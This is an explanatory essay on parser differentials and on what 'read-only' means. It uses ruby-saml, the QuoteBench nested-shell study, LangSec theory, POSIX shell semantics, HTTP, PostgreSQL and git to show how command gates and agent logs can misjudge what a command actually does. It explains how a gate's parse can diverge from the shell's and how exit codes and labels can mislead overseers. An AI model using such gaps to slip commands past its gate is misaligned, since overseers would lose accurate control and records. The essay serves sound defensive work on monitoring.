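A follow-up, *Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data* (2025), examined whether agreement on two pieces carries over to three. In one TCP test, two monitors agreed with recent versions of three operating systems on every overlap of two pieces. With three pieces, five of the six combinations of monitor and operating system disagreed on some cases. Similarly, a gate's parser that agrees with Bash on a list of simple commands may still disagree with it on others. For sufficiently rich input languages, no general procedure can establish that two parsers always agree.

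### Two XML parsers in one library

The two parsers can be in the same program. Ruby-saml is a library that lets websites written in Ruby accept SAML logins. In 2024, GitHub was considering adopting it and invited outside researchers to look for flaws. One of them and a member of GitHub's security team independently noticed that a single function for verifying signatures used two XML parsers, REXML and Nokogiri. According to GitHub, the developers probably added Nokogiri because REXML could not convert XML to the standard form that signatures require.

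To validate an XML signature, the receiver makes two checks. It hashes the signed element and compares the result with the hash in the reference, and it verifies the signature over the list of references. In ruby-saml, each check used data from both parsers.

| Check | Taken from Nokogiri's tree | Taken from REXML's tree |
|---|---|---|
| Is the assertion unchanged? | The assertion, which the library then hashed | The hash to compare it with |
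| Did the identity provider sign the list of references? | The list of references | The signature |

The second check is meant to authenticate the hash used in the first, because the identity provider signed the list containing that hash. But the library verified the signature over the list in Nokogiri's tree and took the hash from the list in REXML's tree. The two lists are identical in an ordinary document. When the parsers interpret a document differently, however, both checks can succeed even though the hash and the signature, as GitHub put it, "have no connection".

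As a result, anyone with one valid signature made with an identity provider's key could log in as any user of a site that relied on that provider. The library's checks would have prevented this if the parsers had agreed. OSV's *CVE-2025-25291* (2025), one of the two advisories about the flaws, rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10 and describes a parser differential that makes signature wrapping possible.

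The maintainer considered removing one of the parsers, but that would have broken existing programs that used the library, so the repair released in March 2025 kept both. GitHub regards the missing connection between the checks as the more fundamental fault. If the library had taken the hash from the list whose signature it verified, it would have been secure in this case even with two parsers. That seems right, so two parsers are dangerous specifically when a decision combines results from both, or when one component decides from P(s) and another acts on Q(s).

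At least one of the exploits also depended on lenient parsing. Nokogiri recorded an error in the document but still returned a tree, and the library did not check the list of errors. Checking it would have stopped that exploit but would not have removed the differential.

Fixing one differential did not reliably fix the next. The first report reached GitHub on 4 November 2024, and eight days later a GitHub researcher found a second differential that made the planned mitigation useless. OSV's advisory from March 2025 listed two releases with a fix, 1.12.4 and 1.18.0. In December, GitLab's *CVE-2025-66567* (2025) reported that the fix for the companion flaw was incomplete in 1.12.4 and earlier versions. The parsers could still build different trees from the same document, which let an attacker bypass the login. Version 1.18.0 was not affected.

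### An extra shell, and no attacker

In all these cases, somebody constructs an unusual input on purpose. Agents can also run into parser differentials with ordinary commands, because their harnesses often pass those commands through an extra parser. For example, to run a command on a remote machine or inside a container, a harness may place the model's text inside another command. One shell parses the outer command, and a second shell then parses what the first passes on.

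Suppose that a model is asked to save a short note and writes this:

    echo 'It costs $5' > note.txt

The command `echo 'It costs $5' > file` saves "It costs $5" to a file, because the single quotes make Bash treat the dollar sign as ordinary text. If the harness pastes the same command between double quotes in an outer command, the single quotes lose their special meaning. The outer shell then reads "$5" as a reference to a stored value, which is normally empty, and replaces it with nothing. The inner shell receives the command without the price and saves "It costs". Both shells have followed the Bash manual, and neither reports an error.

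*QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an added parser of this kind breaks a correct command. The benchmark has 56 tasks in 14 groups, such as writing a file, renaming files, or passing text to another program. Each group has one easy task and three with awkward content, such as quotation marks, dollar signs or several lines of text. The model answers each task with one Bash command. A validator then checks the resulting files, byte by byte where necessary, and accepts any command that produced the right result.

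In their central experiment, Li and colleagues ran each model reply directly, then ran the identical text inside double quotation marks in an outer command. They did not call the model again, so only the added parser can explain a change in the outcome. Success rates fell for all eight models, by 55.4 to 73.2 percentage points. Of 415 replies that had worked when run directly, 123 still worked with the extra parser. Even on easy tasks, success rates fell by 28.6 to 57.1 points, because models use quotation marks and dollar signs in ordinary commands.

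The models also wrote new replies after being told about the extra parser. The prompt changed by one sentence, which said that the reply would go inside double quotation marks in an outer command but gave no advice on handling this. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, with the number of tasks out of 56 in brackets.

| | Run directly | Run through the extra parser |
|---|---|---|
| Model not told of the extra parser | 94.6% (53) | 30.4% (17) |
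| Model told of the extra parser | 55.4% (31) | 91.1% (51) |

A conventional evaluation would compare the two scores for which the model's instructions matched the way its command was run, 94.6% and 91.1%. It would conclude that the extra parser costs 3.6 points, or two tasks. Li and colleagues split this difference into two parts. They write Y with two letters, the first for what the model was told and the second for how the reply was run, with R for the direct path and N for the nested one:

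Y_NN − Y_RR = (Y_RN − Y_RR) + (Y_NN − Y_RN)

−3.6 = −64.3 + 60.7

The −64.3 is the loss caused by applying the extra parser to unchanged replies, equal to 36 tasks. The +60.7 is what the model recovers by writing different replies once it has information about the parser, equal to 34 tasks. The equation is simple algebra, since Y_RN cancels out, but it is informative because replaying the old replies measures Y_RN, which a conventional evaluation never does.

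The remaining figure in the table, 55.4%, shows that the model's new replies suited the extra parser and often failed without it, so the model had not simply learned to write more robust commands. Whether a command is correct depends on which parsers will process it, and a harness makes this failure more likely when it gives the model a wrong or incomplete description of the command's path through them.

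Five of the other models also recovered between 30.4 and 60.7 points. The remaining two recovered nothing, and one did slightly worse after being told.

The benchmark does not show how common the problem is in practice, because Li and colleagues deliberately put awkward text in three quarters of the tasks and left the extra parser unprotected. Escaping the reply, which means marking its special characters so that the outer shell passes them on unchanged, removed all the damage in all 448 pairs of runs. But the extra parser is realistic. When Li and colleagues sent the replies through ssh, a standard program for running commands on another machine, seven of the eight models lost exactly as much as before, and the eighth's loss was within one task of its earlier loss.

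QuoteBench has no gate, and it measures failed tasks rather than prohibited effects. But a gate that parses the model's text before the harness places it in an outer command would check P(s), while the effect comes from Q(s). Examining the text more closely would be of limited use. Li and colleagues ran ShellCheck, an established tool for finding mistakes in shell commands, on the replies that failed only with the extra parser. It flagged 34.6% of them, and the rest were well-formed commands with little to flag.

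### What an exit status of zero is worth

In the note example, the shell would write the wrong text and still return an exit status of zero, which signals success. Li and colleagues counted such cases in a separate set of runs without the extra parser. They ran commands from six models under four conditions, with 4,368 runs in each. In each condition, 41 to 62 runs returned zero but left the wrong result, making up 23.4% to 47.0% of the failures.

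An overseer who looked for failures by searching the log for nonzero exit codes would therefore have missed between a quarter and a half of them. An exit code of zero was still decent evidence in these runs that a particular command had worked. If all the correct runs returned zero, only about 1 in 70 to 1 in 105 of the runs that returned zero had failed.

The reassuring figure depends on the models failing rarely, in about 5% of runs or fewer. With an undisclosed extra parser, GPT-5.6-sol failed about 70% of the time. Li and colleagues don't report how many of those failures returned zero. If a quarter of them did, more than a third of the lines marked "succeeded" would be wrong, even though the shell and the logging software hadn't changed. A log built on exit codes is therefore least reliable when something has gone wrong between the model and the shell, and the exit code doesn't show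 when that has happened.

An overseer reading the log is one more parser of the same string, and may misjudge what the command did. If the record shows "echo 'It costs $5' > note.txt; succeeded", the overseer will apply the usual rules of Bash and conclude that the note contains the price. To check this, they would need the text that the last shell received, or at least a list of the programs that parsed the command on the way. Li and colleagues similarly want published evaluations to report the execution path together with the score.

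## Language-theoretic security and the case for one complete reading

Developers fixed the parser differentials in XML libraries and network monitors one at a time, as people found them. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) argued in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* that designers should prevent such differentials by choosing input formats that programs can check completely and parse identically. In their approach, called language-theoretic security (LangSec), a program checks the whole input against an exact definition before acting on any part of it. For an agent, the gate and the shell would both work from one complete parse of the command.

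The argument depends on a few results about formal languages, some of which the 2011 report gets wrong.

### Languages, grammars and machines

In this branch of mathematics, a language is any set of strings, and a grammar is a finite list of rules that generates them. Two rules are enough for the language of balanced brackets:

    S → ( S ) S
    S → (nothing)

S marks a place still to be filled in. The rules can produce "()", "(())" and "()()", but never "(()". The rules used to produce a string, and the way they nest, form a tree, which a parser recovers. A grammar is ambiguous if it gives some string more than one tree.

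In 1959 Noam Chomsky sorted grammars into levels by the kinds of rules they allow. *Lecture Notes on Automata, Languages, and Grammars* (2019) pairs each level with a type of machine that can recognise its languages. The table adds the deterministic context-free languages, a subset of the context-free languages that is important in the LangSec argument.

| Level | Example of a language | What a machine needs to recognise it |
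|---|---|---|
| Regular | One or more digits, such as 2048 | A fixed amount of memory |
| Deterministic context-free | Balanced brackets, such as (()()) | A stack, where only the top item is accessible, and never more than one possible next step |
| Context-free | Even-length palindromes of a and b, such as abba | A stack, and the ability to guess |
| Context-sensitive | Equal numbers of a, b and c in that order, such as aabbcc | Memory in proportion to the length of the input |
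| Unrestricted | Computer programs that eventually stop | Unlimited memory, and it may never answer "no" |

The machine reads a palindrome from left to right, putting the first half on the stack and comparing the second half with it. It has to guess where the second half begins, because nothing in the string marks the middle. The grammar is still unambiguous, since every palindrome has exactly one parse tree.

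A yes-or-no problem is decidable if some algorithm answers every instance correctly in finite time. The problem of whether a string belongs to a given language is decidable for context-sensitive languages and those lower in the Chomsky hierarchy, but not for unrestricted grammars in general.

### The argument of 2011

Any program that takes input accepts some strings and rejects others, even if nobody has written down which. The accepted strings form a language in the mathematical sense, and the code that sorts them is a recogniser for that language, even if it makes mistakes. According to *Language-theoretic Security*, the LANGSEC programme's website, software that handles untrusted input can be trustworthy only if its developers treat inputs this way.

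The recogniser has to check the entire input before any other code acts on it. Code that processes an input relies on assumptions, for instance that a stated length is the real length. If an input violates them, the program can enter states that its designers did not foresee, and whoever wrote the input has some control over what happens next. In Farrow's *Interview with Sergey Bratus* (2020), Bratus, a co-founder of the programme, says that a bridge designer plans for winds up to a certain speed, whereas a parser has to withstand any input.

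A recogniser can also be too weak for its language. Sassaman and colleagues give an example from SQL, the language programs use to query databases. Several tools for catching malicious queries modelled acceptable ones with a finite-state machine, which can't match brackets nested to arbitrary depth. One group of developers defended this by saying they did not find such nesting in practice. Sassaman and colleagues searched the grammar of PostgreSQL, a widely used database, and found it in four places. However, they advise against making a recogniser more powerful than its language requires, because an attacker who finds a fault in it can use whatever computing power it has.

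When several components handle the same message, they also have to interpret it the same way. For example, a certificate authority read a website's name to its full recorded length, while some browsers stopped at the null character, which marks the end of a string in C. The authority could therefore certify an obscure name that those browsers read as the name of a well-known payment service.

To be sure that two components agree on every possible input, someone has to compare the languages themselves. For two context-free grammars G and H, the question is whether

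L(G) = L(H),

where L(G) is the set of strings that G generates. No algorithm can answer this for every pair of context-free grammars. For deterministic grammars, an algorithm exists. Géraud Sénizergues proved this around the turn of the millennium, in a paper that runs to 159 pages according to Makarov (2022), in *Why the equivalence problem for unambiguous grammars has not been solved*.

Sassaman and colleagues conclude that designers should keep message formats as simple as possible, preferably no more complex than deterministic context-free. They argue that for more complex formats, undecidability practically rules out efficient tools for checking that two components agree. They also conclude that one dedicated parser should process the message before anything else does.

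### Checking the mathematics

The two results about equivalence are correct. The 2011 report also mentions in passing, correctly, that no algorithm can always decide whether one language contains another, even for deterministic grammars. The designer of a gate might well want to decide this, for example to show that every command the gate lets through belongs to a permitted set.

The report also wrongly states that all unambiguous context-free grammars are deterministic. The palindromes are a counterexample, and Makarov notes that most unambiguous grammars are not deterministic. The report therefore treats equivalence as undecidable for everything beyond the deterministic languages, but the known proofs of undecidability use extremely ambiguous grammars. Equivalence for unambiguous grammars was still a recognised open problem in *Multiplicity Problems on Algebraic Series and Context-Free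 Grammars* (2023), and Makarov expects that an algorithm exists. LangSec's dividing line thus marks the limit of the known algorithm, and nobody has shown that equivalence is undecidable for every class of formats beyond it.

The report is also wrong about a familiar feature of programming languages. If one "if" stands inside another and only one "else" follows, the "else" could belong to either. According to the report, the grammar of such a language is at best nondeterministic, and resolving the conflict without new syntax makes it non-context-free. But the ambiguity comes from one way of writing the grammar, not from the language itself. Another grammar can separate statements in which every "if" has an "else" from those in which some "if" lacks one, and so attach each "else" to the nearest available "if". A deterministic parser can handle that grammar.

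A third mistake concerns PKCS#1, a format for the data inside certain digital signatures. The report's proof that the format is not context-free fixes the total length n, which depends on the signer's key. But only finitely many strings have a given length, and every finite language is regular. The format is also regular if n may vary, because it then consists of a fixed beginning, filler bytes above a minimum number, and an ending with one of a few fixed lengths. The difficulty is that the correct amount of filler depends on the key, which is not in the string. In the notation used earlier for commands, the check needs σ as well as s.

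The argument also has a gap where its mathematics is correct. Two grammars with L(G) = L(H) accept the same strings but may give them different trees. Two calculators may both accept 8 − 3 − 2, but one groups it as (8 − 3) − 2 and returns 3, while the other groups it as 8 − (3 − 2) and returns 7. This is a parser differential, even though both calculators accept the same language. An algorithm can decide whether two context-free grammars produce exactly the same trees, even if the grammars are ambiguous. The obstacle in practice is that many parsers are handwritten code with no grammar to compare, and no algorithm can answer such questions about arbitrary programs.

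The advice to keep formats simple still holds, because simple formats make parsers easier to write, compare and test. This is true of formats on either side of the line.

### Seven errors in input handling

Momot and colleagues turned the programme into a list of seven errors that a reviewer can look for in code or in a specification.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Shotgun parsing: checks are scattered through the code that acts on the input | A web framework did not filter file paths, which left the operating system to decide what was valid |
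| Input-handling code with more power than it needs | Search software accepted queries in a full programming language and tried to remove the dangerous parts |
| An input language more complex than deterministic context-free | In an image format, the data could move the point where the program wrote the next pixel |
| Differing interpretations of the input language | Android's verifier and installer parsed the same app differently |
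| An incomplete specification | An obsolete encryption protocol allowed part of a key to travel unencrypted but said little about when |
| An overloaded field | In a protocol for setting clocks, the field that named a key could also mean that no authentication was required |
| Permissive processing of invalid input | In the Heartbleed flaw, a library answered requests that were shorter than their stated length |

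Shotgun parsing mixes recognition with action. The program checks part of the input, acts on it, and then checks the next part. If a later check fails, the program has already acted on input it should have rejected, and its state is hard to predict.

Recognition can also be incomplete when all the checks run before execution. For example, a gate that only searches a command for forbidden words accepts any text that lacks them, without parsing its structure. The shell is then the first component to parse the command fully, and it does so in order to run it.

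Momot and colleagues reviewed 47 vulnerabilities from January 2015 to June 2016 in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They judged that avoiding the seven errors on the list would have prevented 35 of them, or 74.5%. They attributed 13 to shotgun parsing and 11 to processing invalid input, but none to an input language beyond the deterministic context-free level.

The 74.5% may be too high, because the people who proposed the list also classified the flaws, and did so with hindsight. They attributed none of the flaws to language complexity, the subject of LangSec's best-known claim, and the largest group to acting before checking was finished.

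### From "liberal" to "definite"

Programmers often had good reasons for accepting invalid input. Jon Postel, who wrote early internet standards, advised them to be conservative in what they sent and liberal in what they accepted. This made it easier for programs by different developers to work together. But two lenient programs may repair the same faulty message differently, which creates a parser differential.

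Eric Allman sought a middle ground in *The Robustness Principle Reconsidered* (2011). Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2012), in *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle*, agreed that balance was desirable but thought it possible only for simple formats. Their revised rule begins "Be definite about what you accept." They advised programmers to treat valid inputs as a formal language, generate the recogniser from its grammar, and give input-handling code as little computational power as they can.

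They present this as a stricter reading of Postel rather than a rejection. In one formulation, Postel asked programs to tolerate technical errors "where the meaning is still clear". Whether a faulty message is clear depends on which other messages the format allows, because it might be confused with one of them. Clarity therefore depends on the whole format and is hard to establish when the format is complicated.

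An internet standard from 1989 requires that a program that knows four error codes not break when it receives a fifth. Some language-theoretic security researchers approve of this kind of tolerance. The code is in a fixed-size field, so an unknown value does not change how the program parses the rest of the message. A damaged length field, however, may cause the program to misinterpret everything after it.

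Developers sometimes have to support a program that sends faulty messages. Momot and colleagues recommend adding the faulty form to the specification instead of silently repairing the messages. Reviewers can then see what the receiving parser accepts, and other parsers can follow the same definition.

For a gate, being definite means never letting a command run on a best guess about its structure. Claude Code asks a person when it cannot fully parse a command, which fits this rule but does not catch parser differentials. Sassaman and colleagues also warn against trusting data because of where it came from, so a harness has no reason to relax the check for commands its own model writes.

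### The shell as a test case

POSIX, a standard for Unix-like operating systems, defines a core shell language that Bash and other shells extend. This core language violates most of LangSec's requirements.

Regis-Gianas's *Parsing Posix [S]hell* describes why the POSIX shell language is hard to parse. The specification is informal, and the grammar is ambiguous and has ad hoc rules. Even how a word is classified depends on what the grammar allows at that point. For example, "for" opens a loop at the start of a command but is ordinary text in "echo for".

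Parsing can also depend on the outcome of earlier commands. A shell user can define an alias, a word that the shell replaces with other text before it parses a command. Suppose a script defines an alias only if a certain program succeeds, and a later line uses that alias. The later line may be a valid loop if the program succeeded and a syntax error if it failed. No algorithm can predict the outcome for every program, so parsing shell scripts without running them is undecidable. (By default, Bash replaces aliases only in interactive use, so this probably seldom affects a single command from an agent.)

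Jeannerod, Régis-Gianas and Treinen, in *Having Fun With 31.521 Shell Scripts*, attribute part of the difficulty to the way a shell normally alternates between reading a piece of syntax and acting on it. A shell can run the first line of a script before it detects that the fifth is invalid. In most programs this would be a mistake, known as shotgun parsing, but the shell language is designed to work this way.

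A correct parse also leaves a lot undetermined. Greenberg and Blatt (2019), in *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell*, set out to define exactly what each construct does. Much of the work concerns the expansions that a shell performs before it runs a command. Suppose the variable x contains "a b". The command

    ls $x

then lists two files, a and b. With double quotation marks around $x, it looks for a single file called "a b". Without the value of x, a gate that has parsed the unquoted command perfectly can't tell how many files it names, or which ones.

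Greenberg and Blatt built Smoosh, a working shell whose 10,814 lines of code are also the formal definition. To determine what a command does, Smoosh tracks variables, functions, aliases, options, the current folder, running jobs and the last exit status, among other things. It can also make 40 different calls to the operating system.

The standard leaves some of this open. Greenberg and Blatt counted 70 relevant uses of the word "unspecified", for behaviour that the standard does not fix even when the input is valid, and 17 of "undefined", for invalid input. For example, a function may contain "break", the command that ends a loop, while the loop is outside the function. An older version of Bash and the shell zsh end the loop, but most of the shells they examined do not. Two shells can therefore parse a script correctly, build the same tree, and still do different things.

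Smoosh passed all 418 of the POSIX tests that Greenberg and Blatt used. Bash failed four in its strict POSIX mode and eight otherwise, and the four other shells that could run the tests failed between 20 and 35. So the shell's core can be described exactly. But Greenberg and Blatt left parsing out of scope and used the parser from another shell, dash, which does not support some common extensions. A gate built on Smoosh would therefore carefully model a shell that differs slightly from the one agents normally use.

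### Objections to the programme

A theorem about all grammars does not settle whether two particular parsers agree. Someone can prove agreement for one pair, or search for a difference by trying every string in order of length. The search will eventually find a difference if one exists, but it never ends if the parsers agree, so a long search without a result is inconclusive. Undecidability also doesn't prevent useful work on real inputs. Jeannerod and colleagues built a parser that does not run the scripts it examines, and used it to analyse 31,521 scripts from the Debian operating system.

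The 2011 report is therefore too pessimistic where it concludes that partial engineering solutions to undecidable problems must fail. LangSec's defenders can answer that developers rarely do the work even when it is feasible. Sassaman and colleagues looked at tools that checked SQL queries with a different grammar from the database's own. Equivalence can be proved for grammars of the type these databases use, but none of the tools' developers had supplied a proof. Testing is a weak substitute for proof when an adversary chooses the input, and Bratus told Farrow in 2020 that automated testing could not yet search effectively for parser differentials.

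Languages already in use are also hard to replace. Too much software depends on SQL and the shell, and agents write shell commands because the machines they work on accept them. A component does not have to accept the whole language, though. Dejector, a 2005 tool that Sassaman and colleagues describe, starts with the database queries an application is known to need. It takes the database's own grammar, removes every rule those queries do not use, and generates a recogniser from the rest. Because it uses the database's grammar, the tool does not add a second interpretation of SQL. However, it works only with one particular version of the database's parser. A harness could similarly restrict an agent to a strict subset of the shell, but it would then refuse or escalate some harmless commands.

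For an agent's log, the most important objection is that a perfect parse establishes a command's structure but not its effect. Sassaman and colleagues explicitly exclude cases in which two receivers decode a message correctly but respond with different actions. A finite-state machine can recognise "git status", but the command's effect depends on the files and settings that git finds.

A supporter of LangSec could reply that those settings are inputs too, and that git should recognise them completely before acting on them. Bratus mentions research that treats the configuration options of network routers as dialects of a common language, so the approach does extend to configuration. But recognising a configuration file only shows that it is valid, and a valid file can still make git start another program.

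## What the label "read-only" promises

A gate that has parsed a command correctly still has to decide which class the command belongs to. "Read-only" is the most important class, because harnesses commonly run read-only commands without asking anyone. Some also use the label to decide when to start a call. Joshi describes a common design in which read-only calls start as soon as their arguments are complete, before the model has finished its reply, because waiting would add seconds to every read. If the reply then breaks off, the harness discards it, asks the model again and runs the reads a second time. Repeating real reads wastes only a little work, but if one of the calls changed something, the harness has made a change for a reply it discarded and may now make it again.

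### Unchanged relative to what

Let M be the watched state, meaning the parts of the state σ whose changes matter to the person relying on the label. M might be the contents of the files in one folder, or the rows of a database. Write M(σ) for the values of those parts before the command s runs, and σ′ for the state afterwards. Then s is read-only in σ, relative to M, if

M(σ′) = M(σ).

(This assumes that no other program changes M during the run. Otherwise the difference may be somebody else's doing.)

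The equation concerns a single run, but a gate assigns its label in advance, and the command may run in many states. So s is read-only relative to M, without specifying a state, only if the equation holds for every admissible σ. The admissible states are those the label has to cover, such as every project folder on a computer with an ordinary installation of git.

Whether a command counts as read-only can depend on M. The command "cat notes.txt" prints a file without changing its contents, but on many file systems it may also update a record of when the file was last read. The command is read-only if M covers only contents, but may not be if M includes these times. Adding to M never makes the test less strict. If M is empty, every command is read-only, even one that erases the disk, and if M is the whole computer, no command is, because starting a program changes the memory. A useful M lies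 between these extremes, and someone has to choose it.

The read-only policy Li chose for the tests in *ParseGap* prohibits every lasting change to files and the launch of any program not on a fixed list. The ban on launches is a separate condition because a program can start without changing any file. To find changes, Li compared hashes of the files in the workspace before and after each run, and checked two locations outside it. This definition is stricter than most people's everyday idea of "read-only", but it still leaves things out. The comparison would miss a file that a command created and then deleted, and hashes of file contents wouldn't show a change to only a file's timestamp.

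### A request, a promise or an observation

Even with M settled, "read" in a log can mean several things. It may describe a request for information, with no change intended. It may repeat a promise in the tool's interface that this operation never changes M. Or it may record an observation that M was the same after this run as before.

What someone requests, what the tool's label promises and what the tool does can differ in any combination. Someone can ask for information and trigger a deletion. A bug can make a tool labeled read-only change data. An operation with no such label, such as a general-purpose "submit" request, can leave everything unchanged.

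Promises, observations and requests also need different evidence. A promise that a tool is read-only covers every admissible state, so one observed change refutes it, while any number of runs without a change show only that it held in the states tested. An observation that a run changed nothing requires no theory about the tool, but it doesn't show what the next run will do. Evidence about a request has to come from the requester, whose wishes don't determine what the tool does.

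### Safe methods in HTTP

HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages, has had an official label of this sort for decades. Every HTTP request begins with a method, a word for the kind of operation. GET asks for a page, POST hands the server something to process, and DELETE asks it to remove something. The HTTP standard classes GET and three other methods as "safe", meaning that the client, the program sending the request, neither asks for nor expects a change of state on the server. Rose (2017) noted on the HTTP working group's mailing list that the client alone makes that judgement.

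"Safe" therefore describes the request, and the standard allows the server to change things while it answers. Most servers add a line to a log for every request, and the request still counts as safe if the log fills the disk and the server fails. Following a link in an advertisement is also safe, although it often charges the advertiser. The client didn't ask for either effect, so under the standard it isn't accountable for them.

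This definition was meant to let search engines follow links automatically, and let software fetch a page before the user asks for it, without risking damage. The client has to rely on the website's owner for that, so the standard also gives the owner a duty. If an address selects an action, such as deleting a page, the owner must block that action when the request uses a safe method.

*The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) adds a method to HTTP for searches that are too long to fit into an address. Developers often use POST for these searches, but then software between the client and the server can't tell that the request is harmless without special knowledge of that server. The paper limits its promise of safety more exactly, calling QUERY safe "with regard to the target resource", which means that a QUERY asks for no change to the thing being searched. The server may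 still create other resources, such as a page that holds the results.

### The Google Web Accelerator

In May 2005 Google released a test version of its Web Accelerator, which sped up browsing partly by fetching linked pages before the user clicked on them. Hicks (2005) reports in *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security* that a few customers of the software company 37signals soon complained that their accounts had disappeared. Jason Fried (2005) writes in *Google Web Accelerator* that the company was puzzled by reports of "disappearing" pages. The company's applications used ordinary links for deleting things, and the accelerator was following them.

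The applications asked users to confirm a deletion, but the prompt came from a script in the page that ran when a person clicked. The accelerator sent the request without running the script. Passwords didn't help either, because the accelerator worked inside the browser of someone who had already logged in. 37signals blocked the accelerator within half an hour of finding the cause.

Marissa Mayer, then Google's director of consumer web products, told Hicks that the accelerator tried to avoid such accidents by skipping links with a question mark in the address. Links that perform functions usually have one, she said, but she conceded that this assumption might be wrong. Fried acknowledged that deletion technically belonged behind a button, not a link.

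Much of the argument that followed was about the phrase "SHOULD NOT" in the HTTP standard of the time, which said that GET should not do anything other than retrieve. Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, pointed out that internet standards define this phrase to allow valid exceptions. In the comments under Fried's post, the programmer David Heinemeier Hansson argued that many developers had considered a login page a good enough reason for an exception, because automatic programs had never got past one. Others replied that an application that deletes things in response to GET is broken. One commenter noticed that Google's own blogging service used a plain link to delete comments.

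Both sides had a point, because they were defending different meanings of the label. As a request, each GET was safe, since neither the accelerator nor its user was requesting a deletion. As a promise about what the site would do, the label was unreliable, because the developers of these sites had not followed the convention or had not thought it applied to them. As a description of what happened, it was false, because the requests did delete things. A server log that listed a GET request and a success code would not have shown any of this.

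Another commenter, a developer, described a less obvious case from systems they had built, in which opening a record to edit it locked it so that nobody else could open it. A prefetching program would lock every record it could find. The data would stay the same, so an M that covered only the data would show no change, but nobody else in the office would be able to work.

The accelerator also caused trouble without changing anything on the websites. Google's servers kept copies of pages and sometimes gave one user a copy made for another, with the other person's user name on it. Google confirmed this for as many as five sites. "Read-only" means that an action changes nothing, but such an action can still disclose private information.

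### Read-only transactions in PostgreSQL

In HTTP, the client chooses the label, and the website may or may not honour it. A database can enforce the label itself. In PostgreSQL, a user can declare a transaction (a group of commands that the database treats as one unit) read-only. The database then refuses certain commands, including those that add, change or delete rows, create or remove tables, and alter permissions.

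The list also applies to commands inside other commands. EXPLAIN normally shows how the database would run a command, but doesn't run it. EXPLAIN ANALYZE runs the command and measures it. In a read-only transaction, PostgreSQL refuses EXPLAIN ANALYZE if the command inside it is on the list. A gate that classified database commands by their first word would label both forms "read".

According to PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION*, a read-only transaction can still cause some writes to disk. It can also change the rows of a temporary table, which belongs to a single session.

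In *Re: read only transaction, temporary tables*, the PostgreSQL developer Lane describes the read-only transaction as a security mechanism that should prevent "any database changes that are visible to other transactions". Lane's M therefore includes only what other transactions can see. Another participant in the discussion had objected that even a temporary table gets an entry in the database's own catalogue of tables, so creating one would not work on a truly read-only system. That objection is correct for an M that includes the catalogue or the disk.

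Agreement on M evidently did not last, or was never complete. In the 2020 discussion *Re: our checks for read-only queries are not great*, the developer Stephen Frost regretted that participants had been unable to agree on what a read-only transaction means. Developers disagreed about this even though their feature has a written list of forbidden commands, so the word "read-only" in an agent's log is unlikely to have a clear meaning on its own.

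PostgreSQL's "read-only" label is still much better evidence than a GET request, because the program that applies the label also runs the operation and rejects commands that would violate the label. When a gate labels a shell command, a different program does the work.

### Hints from a tool's provider

Agents increasingly use tools that other organisations supply through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools. A provider can attach a read-only hint to a tool to declare that the tool does not modify its environment. The harness can use the hint to decide whether to ask a person before calling the tool.

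The hint is a promise from the server and, unlike PostgreSQL's setting, doesn't block writes. The specification warns that such annotations may not describe a tool accurately, and that clients should not base decisions on them if they come from an untrusted server. The hint is also vague about what must stay unchanged. A search tool that saves every query in its provider's database doesn't change the user's files, and two honest providers could reasonably disagree about whether to mark it read-only.

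Given this warning, a harness can treat the hint as evidence of what the tool does if it comes from a trusted provider. With any other provider, a careful harness can believe the claim that a tool writes but disregard the claim that it is read-only.

### Did "git status" only read?

The HTTP and database examples involve a deletion or a table that somebody would care about. "git status" is a harder case because it may write a file, but nobody minds what it does.

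Git keeps a file called the index in each project's ".git" folder. The index lists the contents chosen for the next saved version, along with details such as each file's size and modification time, which let git skip files that have not changed since the last check. If a file has a new modification time but the same contents, "git status" has to read it again to find that out. It then writes the new time to the index so that the next command can skip the file, but this write doesn't change what "git status" shows on the screen.

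Li found such writes in ordinary work while replaying recorded sessions of coding agents working on real software projects. Under the read-only policy, a gate Li designed approved commands 348 times. In five of these cases (1.4%), a file changed. Each time, the file was the index and the command was either "git status" or "git diff", which shows the changes in detail.

Li counted five violations under the policy as written, and none after exempting index refreshes by these two commands, with a 95% upper bound of 1.09%. Li had fixed both ways of counting before running the evaluation, so the exemption was not a response to the results. Whether the label was false depends on whether those refreshes count as violations.

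| Watched state M | Does M change when "git status" refreshes the index? |
|---|---|
| The contents of the project's own files | No |
| Those files, the saved history, and the contents chosen for the next version | No |
| Every file in the project folder, including git's own | Yes |

One answer is that the label was false, because the policy prohibited every lasting change to a file and the index is a file that changed. A simple program can apply this rule, since it requires no judgement about which files matter. Making an exception for the index would be risky because "git add", which chooses contents for the next version, writes to the same file. A monitor that ignored the index would miss that change, and a hash of the file shows only that something in it is different. The refresh can also interfere with other commands. Git locks the index while writing it, and another git command that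 needs the file at that moment can fail. Comparing the state before and after won't reveal the lock, which is gone by then.

The other answer is that the label was true, because a sensible M for a programmer is the work and its history. The refreshed details are a convenience that git can reconstruct from the files at any time. PostgreSQL and HTTP both allow this kind of bookkeeping under their labels. A gate that applied the strict view would also interrupt people for a command they run throughout the day. They would probably soon approve it without looking, so the gate would be unlikely to make anyone safer.

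The second answer seems better for deciding what to approve, provided that the exemption covers only the refresh and not every write to the file. To check that, a monitor would have to compare the contents that the index lists before and after, instead of the file's bytes. Keeping a record doesn't require choosing between the answers, but the record has to mention an index refresh before an overseer can decide that it doesn't matter.

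The five runs also show why the label needs a statement about σ. If the index is already up to date, "git status" may not write to it. So even when M is every file in the folder, the command can be read-only in one run and not in another, which means the label is true of many runs but not of the command in general.

### Making "read" checkable

An overseer who finds only "read" beside a command has no way to test the word, because it is unclear what would count against it. The record has to identify whose promise it is, which state the promise covers, and whether anything observed the result. For one of the five runs, such an entry might look like this:

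    Command: git status
    Labelled read-only by: the gate, from its built-in list
    State covered: project files, saved history,
      contents chosen for the next version
    Observed: project folder compared before and after;
      .git/index changed, listed contents the same

A stricter overseer can reject the gate's choice of M and still use this entry, since it includes the write that the label leaves out. If the run wasn't monitored, the last field should contain "not observed", because an empty field would be easy to mistake for a clean result.

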